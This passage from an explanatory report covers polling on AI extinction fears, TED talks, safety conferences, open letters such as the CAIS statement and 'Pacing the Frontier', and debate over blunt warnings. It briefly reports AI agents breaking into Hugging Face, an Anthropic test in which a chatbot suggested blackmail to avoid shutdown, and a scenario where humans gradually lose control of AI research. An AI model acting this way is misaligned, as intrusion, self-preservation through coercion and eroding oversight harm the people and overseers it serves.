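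The last of these questions requires people only to worry about a possible threat. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73 percent with the 43 percent that YouGov found in June 2025 would suggest a 30-point rise in fear, but most of it could be due to the wording. Even a small change in wording can mislead. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and personal privacy*, 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. YouGov hadn't asked about AI, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table above.

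The same problem affects questions about slowing AI down. In Politico's poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development to reduce the risks and 31 percent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar preference for slowing AI without stopping it. Some people who support a pause when it is the only restraint on offer would evidently accept a slowdown instead.

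Support for regulation was high before this summer. In YouGov's April survey, 48 percent of Americans wanted much more regulation of AI and another 27 percent wanted somewhat more, a total of 75 percent. A month later, 71 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, 86 percent agreed. YouGov and Quinnipiac asked different questions, so their results don't show that support grew by 11 points.

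### Concern and salience

A person can worry about AI when a pollster mentions it but rarely think about it otherwise. Political scientists therefore distinguish concern from *salience*, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others. Politicians have more reason to act on an issue that decides votes than on one that people merely dislike.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, summarised the results. When people ranked problems without prompting, they put the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. But when asked about AI directly, about 57 percent were concerned about its effect on jobs and about 60 percent about its effect on relationships.

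Seismic surveyed these people before the incidents of 2026, but the American poll for The Argument found a similar gap this year. In that poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it was likely and named AI.

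That 2 percent is little more than would be expected if belief in extinction had no connection with the issues people care about. In that case, 27 percent of the 6 percent who named AI would also believe in extinction, which is 1.6 percent of all voters. Jain's figures are rounded, so the true overlap could be somewhat larger, but believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to make a voter hardly any more likely to treat AI as a top issue. A talk that convinced millions of people of the danger might therefore have little effect on how they vote.

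There are less depressing explanations. Each voter could name only two issues, so AI might have come third for many of them. Some people may expect extinction only in the distant future, and others may think no election could prevent it. Speakers who want political action would have to address these reasons separately from whether the danger is real.

### Why some people reject the CAIS statement

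In one survey of Americans, 59 percent agreed with the one-sentence CAIS statement and 26 percent disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why. This time 31 percent disagreed, and the researchers sorted their reasons into themes. Some people gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
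| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable enough | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

TED speakers have mostly answered objections that few of these people raised. Russell spent much of his talk on why an AI might not let people switch it off. This answers people who expect to keep AI under control, who were 9 percent of those who disagreed and under 3 percent of the whole sample. Only two people argued that AI couldn't do harm because it has no body.

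The most common objection was about priorities. The statement places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people replied that those two dangers were more serious. Others brought up climate change. Younger people were more likely than older ones to name other priorities (43 percent against 28 percent), though the researchers found this only by searching through the data and want it confirmed with a larger sample. Bengio left out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war when he shortened the statement at TED.

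Many of those who answered that AI wasn't a threat *yet* seemed to think this settled the matter. A speaker could spend two minutes explaining that safety research takes years, so it has to start before the danger arrives. That may be more useful than another story about a robot with the wrong goal.

People don't always know why they believe something, and may give whatever reason comes to mind. Answering their stated objection might only lead them to raise another.

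### What people searched for

Search data can show what interests people without a pollster asking them. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends, which measures how popular a search term is over time, to examine worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the CAIS statement came out. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect.

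There was a smaller peak in August 2025, but searches for "AI suicide" rose much more that month, after news that a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero until then, also rose. The news of his death apparently led more people to look up regulation than any statement or summit about extinction had.

Neither peak in searches for "AI extinction" came during or just after a TED conference. This is weak evidence that the talks had little effect, because somebody who has just watched Bengio explain the danger has less need to look it up, and might search for his name instead. Google Trends also gives relative figures, not numbers of searches, so a term that thousands of people looked up could still appear as a flat line near zero on a graph scaled to fit the surge in "AI suicide".

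The researchers warn that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political action. For example, the CAIS statement set off the largest burst of searches about extinction in four years, yet fewer Americans were concerned about extinction that November than in April.

### After the incidents of 2026

The polls from September and October 2026 can't be used to measure the effect of any talk, because other events may also have influenced opinion. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and AI companies disclosed further incidents up to the end of September. The Blaze noted that Politico's pollsters were surveying people while current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and Altman and Musk had agreed with him. Trump called the warnings a "hoax".

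An American who became more afraid of AI that month could have been reacting to the break-in, the employees, the executives, the politicians or a video, and most people probably heard about several of these together. View counts wouldn't help to separate them, because people go to YouTube after hearing frightening news. Talks would then gain viewers because the public was already worried, and a reader could easily mistake the extra views for the cause of the worry.

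Not every answer changed after the incidents. In September, 53 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. In the ABC News and Washington Post poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, the largest share for any risk in the poll. There is no earlier answer to the same question, so it is not known whether that figure rose after the Hugging Face break-in.

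Talks may also have delayed effects. Someone unmoved by Bengio's talk in 2025 might have taken the news more seriously a year later because he had described something like it. Polls would count this person as persuaded by the news.

Better evidence of a talk's influence would first require more frequent polls. Our World in Data, which publishes charts on long-run trends, says that comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare, and that two of the few continuing series appear only twice a year. A pollster would need to question the same people every week and ask which videos they had seen. If people who watched a talk changed their opinions in the week it came out, and similar people who hadn't watched it did not, the talk would be a plausible cause.

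Pollsters would have stronger evidence of the talk's effect if they asked about ideas specific to it. Few news reports mention Bengio's proposal for a powerful AI with no goals of its own. If viewers became more likely to think such a system was possible, they probably got the idea from him or from someone repeating him. TED could also provide an experiment at little cost when it dubs a talk into other languages, by choosing at random which languages to release first. Pollsters could then compare countries that had the dubbed talk with those that did not have it yet.

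### TED, YouTube, films and books

TED now has many competitors for the attention of people who might listen to a warning. AI safety groups have begun paying popular YouTubers to make videos, and The Philadelphia Inquirer gave these view counts in April 2026:

| Video | Views |
|---|---|
| A YouTuber's video paid for by ControlAI | 1.6 million |
| An episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million |
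| The trailer for *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million |
| A video on the channel Species about an Anthropic experiment | 10 million |

These four videos are successes that campaigners and journalists chose to mention, so the fair comparison is with TED's most popular talks on AI rather than a typical one. YouTube also loosened its definition of a view in August, after these counts were taken, so a TED count from this autumn would be inflated by comparison.

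The Species video is about a test in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly at first. Its maker, Drew Spartz, then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper, and the video became a hit. Its content hadn't changed, so its 10 million views partly reflect how well the title worked.

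A trailer's views are a poor guide to how many people saw the film. Tristan Harris, who appears in *The AI Doc* and spoke at TED2025, told Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that the film was meant to reach a mass audience in places like Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas. Shapira said Harris's earlier documentary about social media, *The Social Dilemma*, had reached 100 million people. Netflix subscribers could watch that film at no extra cost, so the size of its audience doesn't show that a documentary in cinemas would do as well.

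Minutes of attention are a fairer measure than views, particularly for books. Someone who spends six hours reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives it as much attention as 20 people who each watch a whole 18-minute talk. The book also answers objections that Yudkowsky didn't have time to address at TED. But a person has to be quite interested already to buy a book about extinction, and many buyers never finish it.

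Campaigners can compare costs by dividing what they spend by the number of minutes people watch. For example, a hypothetical $60,000 video that gets 2 million views of three minutes each costs one cent per viewer-minute. If half of those views last only a few seconds, the cost roughly doubles. If the sponsor's message takes up only one minute of the video, each viewer-minute of the message costs at least three cents. The method also assumes that a minute is worth the same whether the viewer is a teenager or a member of a parliamentary committee. A TED Talk would look very cheap on this measure because TED pays for the filming and coaching, but researchers can't buy a place on its stage.

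The number of newcomers in an audience may matter more than its size, if their views change as easily as those of the newcomers at Harvard. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos about AI and work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70 percent of her audience are women, and that her viewers in Britain, America, East Africa and the African diaspora might not otherwise hear from people who worry about AI. A small audience like hers could include more newcomers than a much larger one that searched YouTube for a talk about superintelligence.

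## How conferences have shaped the debate on AGI

A conference can change a debate without reaching a large audience if the few dozen people attending run laboratories, fund research or write laws. It can do this by introducing people to each other, by making a subject respectable enough for researchers to raise at work, or by producing a text that people who weren't there can sign or quote. Texts and grants leave written records, but the evidence for introductions and respectability is mostly what participants remember, and organisers have an interest in remembering their own meeting as a turning point.

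### Puerto Rico, 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a new organisation, brought about 80 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. The guests included the three founders of DeepMind, Elon Musk, and academics in computer science, economics, law and ethics, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. They didn't make the conference public until it was over, according to a LessWrong forum post from the time, *Slides online from The Future of AI*.

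Most talks lasted about 20 minutes, much like TED Talks, but a panel discussion followed each group of talks. On two afternoons, the guests also had more than two hours for discussions on the beach. In a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Nick Bostrom and Musk gave talks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. Yudkowsky, who feared human-level AI, could therefore question Legg, who was trying to build it, which TED's format rarely allows.

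At least six people in the group photograph later discussed AI at TED: Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sam Harris, Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and Scott Phoenix. The meeting may not have influenced their invitations, since TED and the institute both look for prominent people. But Harris had spent time with many of the leading specialists about a year and a half before his talk, so he was less of an outsider than his lack of credentials in AI suggests.

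The Future of Life Institute claims that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed an open letter by the end. But the attendees were not typical researchers. The organising committee included Russell, DeepMind's founders, and two computer scientists who had already led a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main professional association. The letter was also easy to sign because it called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", a goal that people who dismissed the risk of extinction could support.

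David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, remembers the following years differently. He told Canadian MPs that for most of his time in the field, extinction from AI was a taboo subject and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. His memory and the institute's claim can both be accurate, because the Puerto Rico conference may have made it respectable to work on safer AI but not to say why some of the guests thought the work was urgent.

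The written record is much better. The letter endorsed a detailed list of research priorities, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, wrote that both reflected many of the views the guests had discussed. Thousands of people signed the letter. At the end of the conference, Musk announced a $10 million donation for research on the priorities. Nearly 300 teams applied, and that July the Future of Life Institute awarded $7 million to 37 of them. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy also contributed funding.

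Musk was already concerned about AI when he arrived at the conference, since he had come to speak about an intelligence explosion. The conference gave him a list of projects to fund and brought him together with many people who could do the work, whereas a donor alarmed by a TED Talk still has to find both.

### From Asilomar to The Curve

The institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Bostrom, Harris, Russell, Hassabis and Musk sat on a panel about superintelligence. The meeting produced 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90 percent of the attendees. One was that developers should cooperate so that competition doesn't lead them to cut corners on safety, and another was that AI systems that improve themselves should be under strict controls.

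California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018, but they were not binding, and the one about competition evidently failed. Nine years after the meeting, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Asilomar also led to less funding than the Puerto Rico meeting. The institute's next round of grants, in 2018, came to about $2 million for AGI safety research.

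| Gathering | Who heard the discussion | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | About 80 guests | An open letter, research priorities and a $10 million donation |
| Asilomar, 2017 | Invited guests, with some sessions later put online | 23 principles |
| TED | The hall, then anyone online | Videos with named speakers |
| The Curve, 2026 | A few hundred guests | Attendees' accounts, mostly without names |

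TED provides a public record of its talks but no document to sign. Anyone can watch Greg Brockman's 2023 case for releasing AI in steps and judge it against what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs in his 2023 talk, but a viewer who agreed with him had no draft treaty to send to a politician.

Much of The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley run by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, takes place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. In October 2026 it attracted researchers, laboratory executives, activists, funders, politicians, journalists and a few science-fiction writers. The writer Eli Pariser, who attended as a guest, published the fullest account, *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), in the organisers' own newsletter. He warns that he saw only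 a small part of the conference and that his own interests affected what he noticed.

Even so, he heard things that companies don't say on stage. A friend who worked at one major laboratory listened to a rival's plan for keeping its AI under control and was disappointed to find it "basically the same as ours". The friend said all the laboratories had a plan for the next 14 months and nobody had a reasonable one after that. If this is true, it is alarming, but it reached the public third-hand from an unnamed source, so nobody outside can check it or ask the companies to respond.

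Much of the discussion was about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. One panel began with a scenario for 2027. Early in the year, AI agents write most of the code while people design the experiments. By the middle of the year, the agents run most of the experiments and people read summaries. By the end, the agents set the research agenda and human reviewers no longer reject anything, although nobody ever decided to hand over control. Most of the people Pariser spoke to seemed to believe this timetable, but people who expected slower progress had less reason to attend.

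The guests disagreed about what to do. Congressman Ro Khanna called for a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement, and Yoshua Bengio kept pressing panellists to support a slowdown and a ban. One panellist proposed letting companies use a model for their own research only after it had been public for some months. If a company has to wait six months before each model can help build the next, it can complete at most two rounds a year, however fast its models work.

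In a separate debate, one speaker wanted Congress to legislate urgently. His opponent preferred to make AI companies liable for damage and have them insure each other, with regulation as a last resort for risks no insurer could cover. Pariser doubted that insurance would work in time, since legal claims against social media companies took more than 15 years to appear. He describes no joint statement, set of principles or fund from the weekend, so any effect the conference has will have to come through the people who met there.

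### The 22 words of May 2023

The best-known text in the debate, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement, doesn't seem to have come from a conference. Krueger says he initiated what became the statement. CAIS first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. It then spread to the major laboratories, where some employees signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). By the day it came out, more than 350 people had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

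The photograph from Puerto Rico gives a rough check on the earlier meeting's influence. Roose names five especially prominent signatories: Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Only Hassabis is in the picture. The meeting didn't simply assemble the people who signed eight years later, but it may still have had indirect effects through its grants, or through guests who later talked to colleagues.

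Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. A public statement can thus make a subject respectable without a meeting. If 100 researchers are worried, and each would say so publicly if 50 others did, they will all stay silent as long as each believes they are alone. A confidential conference can correct that belief among its attendees, but a public list of signatures can also correct it among researchers who were not there.

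In March 2023, more than 1,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories. The CAIS statement asked for no particular policy because Hendrycks wanted people who disagreed about the remedy to be able to sign. He also said a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

The statement on AI extinction risk came out on the day American and European officials were expected to discuss AI rules at a Trade and Technology Council meeting in Sweden, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it online and said his government was looking at the issue very carefully. The statement gave officials something to quote, but the executives who signed it already had their attention. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden earlier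 that month to discuss regulation.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a second short text, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of that growth, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

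The open letter had 1,134 signatories when The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026) reported on it, and more than 1,300 by the time of The Curve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes a count from the day of publication, with 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. These were about 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 percent of each company's workforce, as estimated from LinkedIn. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

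Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) repeats a rumour that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the statement, and gives it perhaps a 30 percent chance of being true. The rumour also holds that Altman and Amodei avoided signing so that the statement would look more independent, but Amodei's name is on the list of signatories.

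The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), a hostile investigation by a student newspaper, traces the organisers' jobs, donations and funders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has paid for much AI safety research. The newspaper also found that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at the movement's EA Global conference in 2016. A talk given ten years earlier shows that he has long known people in that movement, but it's poor evidence that the conference led to the letter. The Stanford Review also describes the letter as a call to slow AI development, which is more than its signatories asked for.

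Staff at different AI companies had organised together before. In February 2026, workers at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their employers to join Anthropic in refusing some military uses of AI. They accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other, and argued that this worked only "if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave almost the same reason for signing in July. He wanted to establish common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate.

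The 1,300 signatories agree on less than their number suggests. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, thinks the world must slow down to survive.

The phrase has spread. Amodei called his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and guests at The Curve debated how to regulate pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that by late November OpenAI had proposed a way to measure it. Companies could compare how fast perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, falls in their newest models. The proposal partly answers an objection by the AI writer Nathan Lambert, who argued on the podcast *ModelTalk*, with Schneider and Sun, that nobody can measure the frontier. Lambert still preferred the word "pacing"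 to "pause".

### What laboratory leaders mean by AGI

The programme in Puerto Rico referred to "human-level AI", the CAIS statement to "AI", and the July letter to "automated AI development". None of them contains the term AGI, so signatories didn't have to agree on a definition of it. Speakers at TED do use the term, sometimes with a meaning that differs from what their companies have written.

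Brockman ended his 2023 talk with OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he didn't define AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Viewers who didn't know this definition could have heard the mission as a promise to share a useful invention, without realizing that the company was trying to build something that could do most people's jobs better than they can.

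At TED AI in San Francisco in October 2023, Shane Legg told Chris Anderson that AGI would be able to do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can do, and that it had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. A few weeks later, he and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, a paper that defines several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, and "Competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult. The paper classifies the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging", so by its lowest standard, AGI already existed when Legg made his forecast.

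His definition also leaves out physical work, whereas the one in OpenAI's charter covers most economically valuable work, including plumbing and nursing. An AI that did every office job but couldn't control a robot might meet Legg's definition in 2028 but not OpenAI's. Someone comparing the two companies' forecasts could mistake this difference in definitions for a disagreement about the speed of progress.

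At TED2025, Altman joked that ten OpenAI researchers would give 14 definitions of AGI. He said ChatGPT wasn't AGI partly because it couldn't keep learning and get better at what it was bad at. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter doesn't mention learning, so a system that learned nothing after its release could meet it if it was already good enough at people's work.

At The Curve, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described a "minimum viable superintelligence" that handles text, sound and images, works alone for long periods, and keeps learning and improving. She expected it in perhaps five to ten years. Continuous learning, which Altman treated as missing from AGI, is thus one of three abilities that Toner required for superintelligence, so the headlines "AGI by 2030" and "superintelligence by 2035" could describe much the same machine. Dropping the term "AGI" doesn't remove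 the difficulty, since Pariser reports that recursive self-improvement was also hard to define because AI already writes code, monitors experiments and sometimes proposes them.

### Sincerity and self-interest

A vague, grand-sounding term like AGI helps a company attract investors and staff, and critics suspect that the warnings serve the same purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the CAIS statement was a marketing ploy. TED gives this suspicion some support, since Brockman demonstrated a product there in the same week that speakers discussed extinction.

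His own explanation was that OpenAI hears from people who are excited and people who are concerned, and Axios quoted him as saying, "Honestly that's how we feel." In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) writes more bluntly that he signed the July letter because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that people prefer to assume a hidden motive because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they wrote.

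Actions that require a sacrifice from the speaker are better evidence than such assurances. O'Callahan later resigned from Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), writes that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing existential risk in public, which would make little sense if warnings about that risk were an advertising campaign. However, a company might want its executives to give the warning and its junior staff to keep quiet, because executives can combine the warning with reassurance.

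We can't infer much about the chief executives' motives from either argument. Signing the July letter did Amodei no obvious harm, and if governments did slow the whole industry, the leading companies might stay ahead. He may also be entirely sincere, since a sincere warning can attract recruits as well as an insincere one, and perhaps better. A talented young researcher who fears AI is more likely to join a company whose leader seems to share that fear. Investors' records and job applications from the weeks after a talk could show how much companies gain from it, but not why the speaker gave it.

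The Puerto Rico conference openly raised more money than any TED Talk on AI is known to have raised. It recruited researchers to a neglected problem and found a donor for them, as its organisers intended. The criticism that such events are promotional is stronger when a speaker presents an advertisement as public education.

### Incidents and products

Product releases and accidents have reached officials faster than conferences have. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Congressman Ted Lieu cited the incident when he introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to the Stanford Review. *Pacing the Frontier* came out five days after that.

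Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Arguments about uncontrollable AI had been available to him for years, and he had signed the CAIS statement in 2023. At The Curve, the leader of one laboratory said the incident had made him substantially more concerned that companies would lose control. Pariser calls the break-in an inflection point because it alarmed insiders and also reached people far from Berkeley.

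The incident wasn't the only cause. The writer Jasmine Sun recalled on *ModelTalk* that in mid-August people were aware of it but it wasn't a huge issue, and that the public was much angrier about data centres. Later that month, investigators published reports showing that the break-in had been worse than people thought. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that 27 members of Congress reposted, by the Stanford Review's count. The Review treats the publicity as suspicious because the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation. The timing shows planning, but anyone who resigns to warn the public would sensibly arrange an interview first.

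Years of earlier argument affected what politicians did once they were alarmed. Mowshowitz writes that Congressman Greg Casar already feared extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he was ready to react when the news came. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, had struggled to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room, asking questions such as how much time they had. Soares had attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the same questions were on the programme.

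It is already difficult to work out which events caused which. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the pacing letter, but only about two months later, Sun said on *ModelTalk* that the break-in came shortly after the letter. Anyone relying on her memory would credit the signatories with foresight and miss that the break-in had just frightened many of them.

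## Whether researchers should warn the public, and how bluntly

Soares thinks researchers should have been telling politicians and the public about the danger plainly all along. Others who share his fear think blunt warnings do harm, and some AI researchers think there is no such danger. They disagree about both what researchers owe the public and what works, and they often argue about the two questions at once.

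### The case for bluntness

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares asks people to say what they actually believe about the dangers "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. His main reason is that listeners notice how a speaker feels about his own words. Someone who seems ashamed of thinking that AI will kill everyone encourages them to find the idea shameful too, whereas they are more likely to take it seriously if he treats it as an obvious and serious threat. Soares suspects that people who expect a bad reaction are often just uncomfortable about disagreeing with those around them.

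*A case for courage* argues from experience, but an experimenter could test its claim about confidence by having an actor read the same warning confidently to one group and apologetically to another. One reader replied that confidence is different from pressure. A speaker can state a belief and leave listeners free to reject it, but opening with "we can all agree" presumes their agreement.

Another argument for bluntness is moral. Suppose a researcher thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but tells a parliamentary committee that it "raises important safety questions". Her statement is true, but it gives the committee a false idea of what she thinks. Its members may then give the problem only as much time and money as any ordinary safety question, without knowing that she would consider this hopelessly inadequate.

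Yudkowsky is equally blunt about policy. In his 2023 article for Time, he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and some critics called this a disguised incitement to violence. He defends the wording in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He says some treaties are never enforced, and he wanted readers to know that the one he was proposing would have to be. He also thinks governments must know in advance exactly what would provoke an attack. He mentions a historical account in which Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for a willingness to give way.

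Bengio's case for speaking out doesn't depend on disaster being likely. He told the podcaster Taylor Owen that even a small chance of an existential catastrophe is a reason for great caution. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than most estimates of the toll of the Second World War. But that figure depends on the 1 percent estimate. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll is 80,000, and nobody can measure which probability is closer. Caution could also do harm, since slower AI research could delay medical treatments.

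### Reasons for restraint

Many people who want milder warnings worry about credibility. In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, complained about predictions of extreme events that "haven't come to fruition", as Angelo reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (2026). Angelo supported him by noting that American employers had added 178,000 jobs in March and that most of the 6,000 executives in one study had seen little effect from AI on their operations. But the forecasts Angelo quoted were about office work and came from the heads of Anthropic and of Microsoft's AI division. People who warn of extinction can apparently lose credibility because of someone else's forecast about a different subject.

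If a disaster doesn't happen, a speaker who warned of it loses more credibility the more certain he sounded. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker is right about the risk and that AI is harmless. The speaker gives a 10 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and ten years pass without one. The listener should still think there is a 47 percent chance that the speaker was right, because a decade without disaster was likely either way. If the speaker had said 95 percent, the listener should put that chance at about 5 percent. A researcher can therefore be blunt about a modest risk without losing much credibility if no disaster happens.

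Yudkowsky avoids this problem by not giving a date, but that also makes his forecast hard to test. If he is right about extinction, no one will survive to see the forecast confirmed, so only smaller incidents can make such a speaker more credible while people can still act on the warning.

Another worry is that blunt warnings will lead to despair. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity wasn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard. Kraus (2025) recalls this in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Someone who believes that nothing will work has little reason to write to a politician. Despair hasn't stopped Yudkowsky from campaigning for a treaty, but he isn't a typical member of the public.

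A warning can also polarise people. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to both sides had polarised the field. She said politicians now treat AI safety as a cause to embrace or resist, when they should pay more attention to AI's effects on civil rights. Polarisation is especially harmful to Yudkowsky's proposal for a treaty, because ratification takes the votes of two thirds of the US Senate. Neither party has that many seats, so a message that wins over only one of them will fail.

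Some critics also fear that talk of superhuman machines makes the companies building them look more impressive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that helping the companies isn't why advocates sound the alarm, but he saw a real risk that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. This is an argument for being blunter about remedies, because a speaker who says AI could end the world and then asks only for more research gives companies little to object to and a claim they can use to attract investors.

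### Reactions to Yudkowsky's talk

Yudkowsky's 2023 TED talk divided even people who agreed with him. On a forum where many readers already feared AI, one who said they worked in the field because of Yudkowsky called the talk "still terrible", though much better than his other appearances. This reader thought Yudkowsky was polarising the subject, which would be very hard to undo, and should improve quickly or step aside.

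Another reader noticed uncomfortable laughter in the hall but also an enthusiastic standing ovation, and guessed that the audience stood because Yudkowsky was visibly upset, spoke bluntly and didn't seem to be after status. A more polished delivery might have made his ideas sound more respectable but made him seem less sincere. The critic partly conceded the point, agreeing that Yudkowsky hadn't sounded condescending this time and that condescension might have been the real problem all along.

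A third reader said that wording that is too extreme leads people to group the speaker with those who warn about UFOs, while wording that is too mild gives them no reason to act. The reader suggested finding out which parts of the message people fail to understand, or describing what AI can already do and letting the audience work out the rest. Others wanted speakers to replace examples about paper clips and nanotechnology with ones about hacked nuclear plants or blackmailed officials. The replacements are easier to believe, but they describe a smaller danger than the one Yudkowsky had in mind, and listeners might reasonably conclude that better computer security would deal with it.

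The discussion is weak evidence about ordinary viewers, because most of the participants were guessing how people unlike themselves would react. When one of them asked the critic for a comparison that would show Yudkowsky was polarising, the critic had only an impression that opponents mentioned him often and angrily, which they might have done because he was the loudest. A local TEDx group had put the video online before TED did, and several readers mistook it for a TEDx talk. That probably lowered their opinion of it, since some of them thought very little of TEDx.

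### People who reject the warning

Yann LeCun has called people who warn of severe and imminent danger "professional scaremongers", and said it was a simple fact that those terrified of AGI rarely build AI models. The pseudonymous writer jai quoted these remarks in a 2023 video script to rebut them, pointing out that Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, had both become alarmed. Sam Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

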